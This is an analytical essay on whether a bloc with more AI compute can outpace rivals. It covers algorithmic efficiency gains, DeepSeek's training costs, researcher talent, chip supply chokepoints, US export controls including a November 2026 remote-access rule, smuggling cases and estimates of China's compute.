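| Scher | 20 times | 2 to 200 | Catching up with earlier models |

Scher's figure is the highest partly because catching up is easier than leading. A lab that is catching up already knows the result is possible and can use distillation. B can therefore very quickly reduce the compute needed to match what A has already done, even if it can't develop new capabilities at the same rate.

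Even a reliable figure would not show how much of the saving came from ingenuity, because the value of an idea can depend on how much compute is used with it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations. They trained small models, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same score. At small scale, all the improvements they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. At a higher target score, which takes more compute to reach, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew to a factor of 29.

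They then extended the trend to the large training runs of 2023 and estimated a total saving of 3,360 times. Counted in doublings, 88 percent of it came from the Transformer and from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from, both of which save more compute at larger scale. By their figures, when compute grows about fourfold in a year, the saving relative to an LSTM grows by about 63 percent. A bloc with a tenth of the compute would therefore get a little less than half the saving from the same ideas.

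This is good evidence for the first premise if it holds, but it extrapolates from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI calls heroic. The finding also concerns past advances. Both blocs already use Transformers, so A gains an extra advantage from scale only if the next important ideas also help more at larger scale.

Epoch AI notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Labs now filter their training text heavily, generate some of it artificially and pay outside firms for more. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. So labs buy part of what economists would record as ingenuity, though not always in the form of chips.

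### The DeepSeek case

DeepSeek is the hardest case for the view that compute decides everything. In late 2024 the Chinese lab released V3 and reported training it for 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had adapted to American export rules. Meta had used 30.84 million hours, about eleven times as many, on the better H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out.

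Like the Chinese models that Chan described, DeepSeek's V3 saves compute by using only some of its parameters at a time and working with less precise numbers. It also compresses its working memory of what it has read. Most of the ideas in the model came from elsewhere. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for V3 and found that DeepSeek had developed five, though even that count may be too high because labs tend to cite their own work.

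The elevenfold figure somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency advantage. Meta is reputed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods in training Llama 3.1 405B, so the gap with a better-designed American model would have been smaller. DeepSeek's reported chip hours also cover only training, not the research that came before it. If research took 80 percent of the project's compute, as Interconnects reports for other labs, the total would be about 14 million chip hours. Some critics doubt the reported hours themselves.

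In January 2025 DeepSeek followed with R1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model a few months earlier with o1, and R1 came close to o1's performance with less training compute. Epoch AI says this is unsurprising if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. DeepSeek still had to work out how to build such a model, though it knew from o1 that one was possible.

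DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had a reason to say so, since his company would benefit from looser controls, but the lab that had done more than any other to save compute still wanted more of it.

### Does scarcity help?

After R1, John Villasenor argued for the Brookings Institution that "scarcity fosters innovation". He wrote that American controls had pushed Chinese companies to use compute efficiently, and that once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the chips and the methods to use them efficiently. IAPS, which quotes him, agrees that the shortage led some Chinese companies to concentrate on efficiency, but denies that having less compute is an advantage overall. It points out that companies are buying as many chips as they can. If having less compute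 were an advantage, they would be selling their chips, and the best ideas would come from universities, which have few.

IAPS also points out that companies with plenty of compute use efficient methods too, and train larger models with what they save. If B's researchers halve the compute a model needs, B's million chips can do the work of two million. But if A adopts the same method, its ten million chips can do the work of twenty million, and the compute gap is still ten to one. The gap shrinks to five to one only while A can't or won't copy the method. DeepSeek published extensive details of how it trained V3, so A could copy those methods almost at once, but the leading American labs keep many of theirs secret.

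Villasenor's argument about skills is stronger. Engineers who have spent years getting the most out of weak chips may be better at it than rivals who never had to, and A can't learn all of that skill from a published paper. Barnett likewise expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments, abandon poor ones sooner and look for ideas that suit small systems. That should make B better at building models that need little compute, but it's a less promising way to discover methods that only work at a very large scale.

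Chinese labs are under considerable pressure to economise on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

### Where the researchers work

If research talent could easily substitute for compute, China would be well placed. About 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026). If the trend of the past ten years continues, China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that China's share of the hundred most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

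China now has 1.16 times as many researchers as the United States. If B has the same advantage over A but only a tenth of A's compute, the production function gives B 48 percent of A's research output at an elasticity of 2. With twice as many researchers as A, B would produce 75 percent. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same increase in researchers would raise B's output only from 18 to 19 percent of A's. China's growing advantage in researchers could therefore make up for much of a chip shortage or almost none of it, depending on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

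The remaining 31 percent of top researchers work for organisations in other countries, some of which are American allies. An American-led bloc might therefore still have more of the world's best researchers than China does.

China's results suggest that top researchers alone are not enough to lead in AI. American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 35, according to Stanford HAI, even though China had at least as many top researchers. Either a shortage of compute or a shortage of money could explain the gap. Private investment in AI in 2024 was nearly twelve times as high in the United States as in China, though the Council on Foreign Relations warns that this figure excludes heavy spending by the Chinese government.

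### When ingenuity runs on chips

All of this assumes that researchers are human. Labs are trying to build AI systems that do research themselves, and to the extent that they succeed, a bloc can get more researchers by running more chips. Whitfill and Wu model a lab's research labour as its human staff plus the number of AI researchers it can run. They calculate that number by multiplying the lab's inference compute by the efficiency of its software, then dividing by the compute that one AI researcher needs.

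Suppose A and B each have 1,000 human researchers and equally good software, and each uses the same share of its chips for AI researchers. If A can run AI equivalent to 9,000 more researchers, B can run the equivalent of 900, so A leads in research labour by 10,000 to 1,900. As AI does more of the work, the ratio approaches ten to one, the same as the compute gap. B then has a tenth of A's compute and a tenth of its research labour, and the formula gives it a tenth of A's research output at any elasticity. Automated research would therefore rule out the 43 percent of A's output that B could produce with equal human staff if the elasticity were 2.

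A tenfold advantage in research effort would probably not bring progress ten times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accounts for this duplication. If the rate of progress grew only with the square root of effort, a state with ten times its rival's research effort would advance about three times as fast from the same starting point.

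People will also matter for as long as AI can do only part of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the tasks left to humans could slow down the rest, so that extra chips to run AI researchers would add less and less. Meanwhile, China's larger pool of human researchers could become more valuable, because each would direct many AI assistants. Once AI can do those tasks too, the size of that pool will matter much less, and the number of researchers a bloc can put to work will depend mainly on how many chips it has to run them.

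## What it takes for a state to control compute

The second premise is that one bloc can hold most of the compute and deny it to another. A government can control chips in four ways. Its companies can own them. It can host them, which lets it inspect the data centre or cut off the power. It can veto their supply by stopping new chips from reaching a buyer. It can also veto their use by deciding who may run programs on chips already installed.

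Control over compute is often split between governments. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that American companies such as Oracle had added data centres in Malaysia, probably for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and other clients. In a data centre like that, an American company owns the chips, Malaysia hosts them, Washington can block the next shipment, and a Chinese company trains its models there. Someone counting chips by owner would credit them to the United States, by location to Malaysia, and by user to China. The user matters most to whether compute gives a state a lead in AI, because the user ends up with the model.

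Even chips on American soil can serve a rival. Patel described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and Google. ChinaTalk notes that the newest American rule doesn't cover a Chinese firm renting chips in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this.

The US government also claims the power to restrict the use of chips that no American company makes or sells. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American law, because Huawei had probably produced them in violation of export controls (Wiley Rein, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance*, 2025). A data centre operator in Shenzhen has little reason to take this warning seriously, though a bank in Frankfurt probably would.

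### Who can stop a chip

Nvidia designs its chips with specialised software and sends the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry uses lithography machines to print the circuits on silicon. Packaging then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data as fast as the processor needs it. The finished chip needs a data centre with enough electricity.

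| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | United States, partly Germany |
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon for older types | Netherlands, Japan, and the United States through American parts |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
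| Fabrication | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, South Korea, and the United States through its tools |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan |
| Electricity | Local utilities | The host country |

Lithography is the narrowest chokepoint. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Electricity is the hardest input to restrict, since no foreign government can cut off China's supply.

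The United States applies its export controls to foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule. If a company in Taiwan makes an advanced chip with American tools or software, the US government claims the right to forbid its sale to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls, extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). The same package of rules restricted high-bandwidth memory. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the package aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

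### If an ally defects

No country, including the United States, can make a frontier AI chip entirely by itself. The power to block supply therefore belongs to a coalition that includes Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These governments have their own reasons to restrict sales to China, but the restrictions cost their companies money. Samsung and SK hynix also run memory factories in China, which now depend on annual American licences for their chipmaking tools, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a post by the data-centre contractor Introl.

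A could lose an ally and still keep B from making frontier chips if its allies control different steps. Suppose B lacks four things it needs to make the chips, each from a different ally of A, and each ally has a 20 percent chance of defecting over the next few years. If they decide independently, the probability that B gets all four is 0.2⁴, or about one in 600. Finished chips are much harder to deny, because B needs only one source. If ten countries host them and each has an independent 10 percent chance of letting them reach B, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

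The allies would probably not decide independently. They all respond to American pressure, and several might relax their controls if the United States did. B also has weaker substitutes for most of the missing steps, so it could still benefit if only one ally lifted its controls. Chinese factories can already make AI processors, so more memory from South Korea would quickly let them finish more chips. Dutch sales of extreme ultraviolet machines might matter more eventually, but China would need years to install the machines and learn to use them well.

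Taiwan's defection would be the most damaging, because TSMC could both make and package Chinese designs. Washington could threaten to cut off TSMC's American tools, but cutting them off would also stop production of most American AI chips. A war or blockade could stop that production even if Taiwan did not defect. The United States therefore depends on Taiwan both for its own compute and for denying compute to China.

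### From selling chips to renting them

The United States began by restricting supply. Its October 2022 controls covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, including the H800 that DeepSeek later used. In October 2023 the government changed the test so that slower data exchange no longer exempted a chip. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) describes the package as an effort to close loopholes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tightened the rules for chipmaking equipment.

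The 2023 rules also barred companies from exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. But the rules did not specify whether renting out a chip's computing power counted, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips therefore appeared free to rent them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

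In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to control where chips went worldwide. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), it required licences for all countries, put 18 of them in a favoured first tier, and limited how many chips some data-centre operators could place in each country. It also controlled the parameters of advanced closed models. Allies and American AI companies objected that it would weaken American competitiveness. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had no replacement ready, but it warned data centres that training models for Chinese companies could get them into trouble if the models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

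Policy on direct sales changed even faster. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay under the 2023 limits. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025, agreed in July to allow it, and in August arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. On 8 December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell "approved customers" in China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, in return for 25 percent.

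The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect in January. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains that officials had presumed they would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. Under the new policy, they consider each application on its merits. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number sold for use in the United States, and require Chinese buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Once the chips are in China, however, Washington depends largely on the buyer to report honestly.

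The status of rented compute remained uncertain. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that exporters still needed a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, but that legitimate data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give a significant amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has bought its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. The American government is therefore trying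 to veto the use of chips that it has already allowed companies to export.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese lab with a cluster just below the threshold would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so it could not train a very large model. It could still match the reported chip hours of DeepSeek V3's training in about five months.

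In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies to several data centres together if they share work as a single system. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that indirect access counts, so using a middleman shouldn't help anyone avoid the rule. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule also covers operators that use the chips to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

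The rule goes further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, requiring a licence for advanced chips regardless of who will use them, on the grounds that the risk of diversion there is unusually high. American-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

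The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a customer sees. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says the exemption covers only systems that don't generate content, and that companies must make a submission to the government to use it. But ByteDance and Alibaba both run recommender systems and build advanced AI models, and the same chips can do both jobs. McGuire, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the exemption could create a huge loophole. DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance.

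Another provision concerns chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make. A foundry may not know whether a design is for a phone or a data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required foundries and packagers to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip, though they could overcome the presumption in several ways. The new rule removes some of these, depending on where the designer or its parent company is. Holland & Knight point out that Taiwanese designers can still qualify as "authorized", but Israeli ones can't and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such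 as Xiaomi.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. In guidance from 1 December, the bureau gave the deadline as 17 February 2027 and said it would decide applications case by case, Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's official term for AI.) Operators that miss the deadline face future export restrictions.

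A court might reject some of this. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to its rules, because the provider sends the customer no chips, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The bureau now maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

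The rule has already had some effect. Damac, a Dubai-based operator that provides infrastructure for Alibaba, gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Operators in the region are looking for American customers. If they succeed, the United States will gain some of the compute that China loses, and the gap between the two will widen more than if the chips sat idle.

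### Dummy servers and missing chips

A state can enforce a veto over exports only if it can detect violations. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers abroad, with one for all of Southeast Asia. It expects to have 20 by the end of 2026, and possibly 65 a year later if Congress funds them. In December 2025 one of these officers visited a Southeast Asian warehouse to check a company's Nvidia servers. According to an indictment, the company had already sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, and it showed him dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is still in progress.

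A much larger case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation. An investigation doesn't prove the company broke the law, but the reported purchases show how much compute could pass through a single intermediary.

The new rule could also encourage smuggling. A small operator with only Chinese customers may lose its income in February and still have a building full of valuable chips. Some in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that such companies may find it more profitable to disappear and send their hardware to China. Washington would then lose whatever influence it had over the chips while they were in a country willing to admit its inspectors.

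Host governments can see information that American officials can't, such as a building's electricity use. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia wants to keep its access to American technology and its good relations with Beijing, so its cooperation may depend on what each side offers.

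### Training across many sites

A state would find it harder to control how chips are used if a lab could train one large model across many small data centres. The chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, so companies put them close together with very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before it shares an update. In their tests, eight groups exchanged data 500 times less often than in ordinary training and produced a model that was about as good.

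In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, on at most 112 H100s at a time. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it is weak evidence about training at the frontier. But Google had already trained its much larger Gemini Ultra across several data centres with fast connections between them.

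Suppose a Chinese lab rents 700 H100s from each of a hundred unrelated operators and connects them itself. Every operator stays below the threshold, yet the lab has 70,000 chips. The rule might treat the sites as linked, but an operator that sees only its own customer may not know that the others exist. Decentralised training can therefore make compute harder to police, but the lab would still have to get the chips from a hundred willing operators, keep slow connections from leaving them idle much of the time, and avoid attention.

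### Lobbying and reversals

The companies that Washington has to police profit from the trade it wants to restrict. Nvidia and the cloud companies that rent out its chips earn more when they can sell to more customers. The government itself stands to collect a share of H200 sales to China. Chinese companies lobby too. Xiaomi, whose phone chips the foundry provision affects, recently hired a former Trump adviser, according to ChinaTalk.

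The government is also divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale read this as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. The Commerce Department now has to enforce it, though critics accuse the department of stalling on chip diversion. But the department can choose to be strict. When ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, it returned the applications without approving them.

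To limit a rival's compute, a government has to maintain its controls year after year, because it can't take back chips the rival buys during even a single lapse. Suppose A relaxes its controls for one year and sells B 500,000 chips from new production, while its own stock stays at ten million. B's stock rises from one million to 1.5 million, and the compute gap falls from ten to one to less than seven to one. If A restores the ban the following year, B keeps the chips until they wear out or become obsolete.

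### What China can withhold or refuse

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets and some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them. In October it announced much broader controls. These would have applied to foreign-made products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the American rule applies to foreign chips.

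On 29 September, the United States had adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company they owned at least half of. Six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025), and China suspended its October controls. China had shown that it could get the United States to suspend an export control, though rare earths may not have been the only reason, since the deal covered other matters too.

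China's control over rare earths gives it leverage similar to what the United States has over chips. Each threat to cut off supply encourages the other side to find new suppliers, so a government that uses its leverage often may eventually lose it. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and for now China can hurt the United States by withholding rare earths if Washington tightens its chip controls.

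Beijing can also refuse the chips it is allowed to buy. After Washington cleared the H20 for sale in 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws and discouraged companies from ordering the chip. This leaves Chinese labs with less compute in the short run, but it guarantees customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. The applications from ByteDance and Alibaba suggest that both companies would still like American chips, at least for their data centres abroad.

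The November rule, like Beijing's own policy, pushes Chinese developers towards domestic chips. Triolo told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its processors. Chan expects the labs that have already adapted to domestic hardware to have a head start, and thinks the change could eventually make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign controls. If he is right, the longer the United States succeeds in denying chips to China, the more reason Chinese companies have to stop relying on them.

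## The size of the compute gap and how fast it could close

Published estimates put American compute at anywhere from three to sixteen times China's. Much of the disagreement is about what to count.

The lowest ratio, about three to one, comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. This count treats weak and strong chips equally. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were H20s and similar weakened models. An H100 calculates more than six times as fast as an H20, so those chips would do the work of only about 300,000 H100s. But the count also leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

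In 2025 people often quoted shares of AI compute of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, a ratio of five to one. Those shares came from a partial list of AI supercomputers grouped by host country, so chips that a Chinese lab rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

Newer estimates measure performance and try to include all the compute Chinese companies use, whether in China or abroad. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and foreign rentals, and estimated the total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's compute. A companion ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work Chinese AI companies need chips to do, came to 2.8 million but involved much more guesswork.

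In October the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think-tank that wants tighter controls, put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. CSIS's figure is also 4.6 million, but this is a coincidence because CSIS was counting chips of any strength. In November ChinaTalk estimated that China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of its supply, which implies a total of about six million.

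The ratio of sixteen to one also comes from IFP, which applies it to compute for training. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies it to all AI computing power, but that doesn't fit the supply figures. Sixteen times 4.6 million is about 74 million H100-equivalents. The world had a little over 20 million at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million in 2026. Other chipmakers would have to produce far more than Nvidia this year to make up the difference.

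A ratio of six or eight to one is more plausible for total compute. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026 and American companies hold three quarters of them, those companies would have about eight times IFP's figure for China, or six times the figure that ChinaTalk's numbers imply.

Chinese statistics give computing power in exaflops, or billions of billions of operations a second, but an exaflop figure means little without the number of bits used in the arithmetic. *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа, reports an official's figure of 2,592 exaflops for AI at the end of September, up 146 percent in a year. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at about one petaflop (a thousandth of an exaflop), China has the equivalent of 2.6 million H100s. CSIS rates an H100 at four petaflops,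 using less precise arithmetic, and by that measure China would have the equivalent of only about 650,000.

| Estimate of China's compute | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, for the end of 2025 | 4.6 million chips | Chips of any strength, none smuggled or rented abroad |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.7 million H100-equivalents | All sources |
| IFP, October 2026, in ServerNews | 4.6 million H100-equivalents | All sources |
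| ChinaTalk, November 2026 (implied) | About 6 million H100-equivalents | All sources |
| Chinese official, in 24 часа, September 2026 | 2.6 million H100-equivalents, if 16-bit | China's own computing capacity |

### How much one lab can use

CSIS expects China to make up for its smaller total by concentrating chips in one place for one lab. It judged that China could already match the largest American training cluster of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, and could probably build clusters of several hundred thousand. It expects this approach to stop working by about 2030, when a single frontier model may require millions of chips.

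So far China has not concentrated its domestic chips on that scale. Official figures list 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that the campus has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest American site, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

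China's rented chips are much more concentrated. According to ChinaTalk, three data centres in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Having so much compute in a few places makes it easier for a lab to train a large model, but also easier for American officials to stop it.

### Seven dollars to one

American companies are also spending much more on new compute. In April Chan told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years. In May CNAS (2026) put the American figure at almost $700 billion with Oracle included. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), an article on an investment website, cites later Goldman Sachs projections of $764 billion for the five American companies and $102 billion for Alibaba,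 Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1.

The controls could be causing low Chinese spending, since companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. McGuire, who helped make the policy he is defending, gives this as the main explanation for the difference in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In December 2025 he cited a Goldman projection that Chinese spending would stay roughly flat and the ratio would rise to nine by 2027. In some of the analyses that Heffernan cites, Chinese spending instead grows by more than 80 percent a year, slightly faster than American spending.

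Chinese labs are also short of money. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Even if Washington lifted every restriction now, China could probably close only part of the gap unless its government or richest technology companies paid for the rest.

### Where China's compute comes from

IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's compute supply to remote access and another fifth to smuggled chips, according to the Hindustan Times. That is about one million rented and 0.9 million smuggled H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million. The remaining 2.7 million or so come from chips made in China or bought legally from abroad.

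Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. *Chinese Nvidia alternatives project massive sales as AI chip demand surges* (Cao, 2026) reports that the smaller Chinese designers Moore Threads and Hygon are also growing, helped by the gap that American controls left in the market.

**Licensed imports and stockpiles.** China bought many American chips while they were legal, including 790,000 A800s and H800s by CSIS's count. The January policy on H200s could have added many more. McGuire had calculated that three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the policy as one of Washington's mixed signals.

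H200s haven't entered China in large numbers, because Beijing has in effect blocked imports to help its own chipmakers. The Hindustan Times reports that many H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, and that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold big stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. Beijing granted those three companies exceptions to its import restrictions in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. China therefore has a reserve it could use if the shortage became severe.

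Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, but at its upper bound, smuggled chips made up most of China's AI compute. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS, an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, traced only $13.4 million of advanced Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025, but it counted only shipments whose records named the chips.

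**Remote access.** Rented compute grew quickly in 2026. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, where the tenants are probably Chinese. IFP expected China's rented compute to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, almost a third of the country's total.

Rented chips also matter more than their share suggests, because they include the newest types and sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the compute China can use to train the most advanced models. It cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have rented or smuggled these chips.

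### What the November rule could remove

If a third of the compute available for frontier training is rented, the November rule on remote access could seriously set back Chinese companies. ChinaTalk modelled the rule's effect as a compute delay, the number of extra months Chinese companies would need to reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. The model counts all installed compute, including foreign rentals, in clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

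How far the rule would set China back depends largely on the share of China's rented compute that it actually stops, which ChinaTalk calls its effective reach. Reach depends on which data centres the rule covers, how many licences Washington approves and how much compute leaks through middlemen. Uncertainty about reach explains about half the spread in the model's results. For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute falls a bit more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half would set China back roughly six months, the figure in ChinaTalk's headline, and stopping all of it about a year.

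A simpler calculation gives a similar result. Suppose rented chips make up a share r of China's usable compute, the rule stops a fraction f of them, and the total grows by a factor g each year. Then

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f × r)) / ln g

IFP's forecast implies that g is about 1.9. With f at 0.1, the delay is about 0.6 months if r is one third and about one month if r is one half. ChinaTalk's higher figure for 2028 therefore makes sense if Chinese companies would otherwise have rented a growing share of their compute. The formula also shows that a rule causes a longer delay when the rest of China's supply grows slowly, because replacing the lost chips takes longer.

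Even a perfectly enforced rule against renting compute to China would change the compute gap only moderately. If China has 3.6 million usable H100-equivalents and loses the 1.2 million that it rents, the gap grows by half, for example from 10:1 to 15:1.

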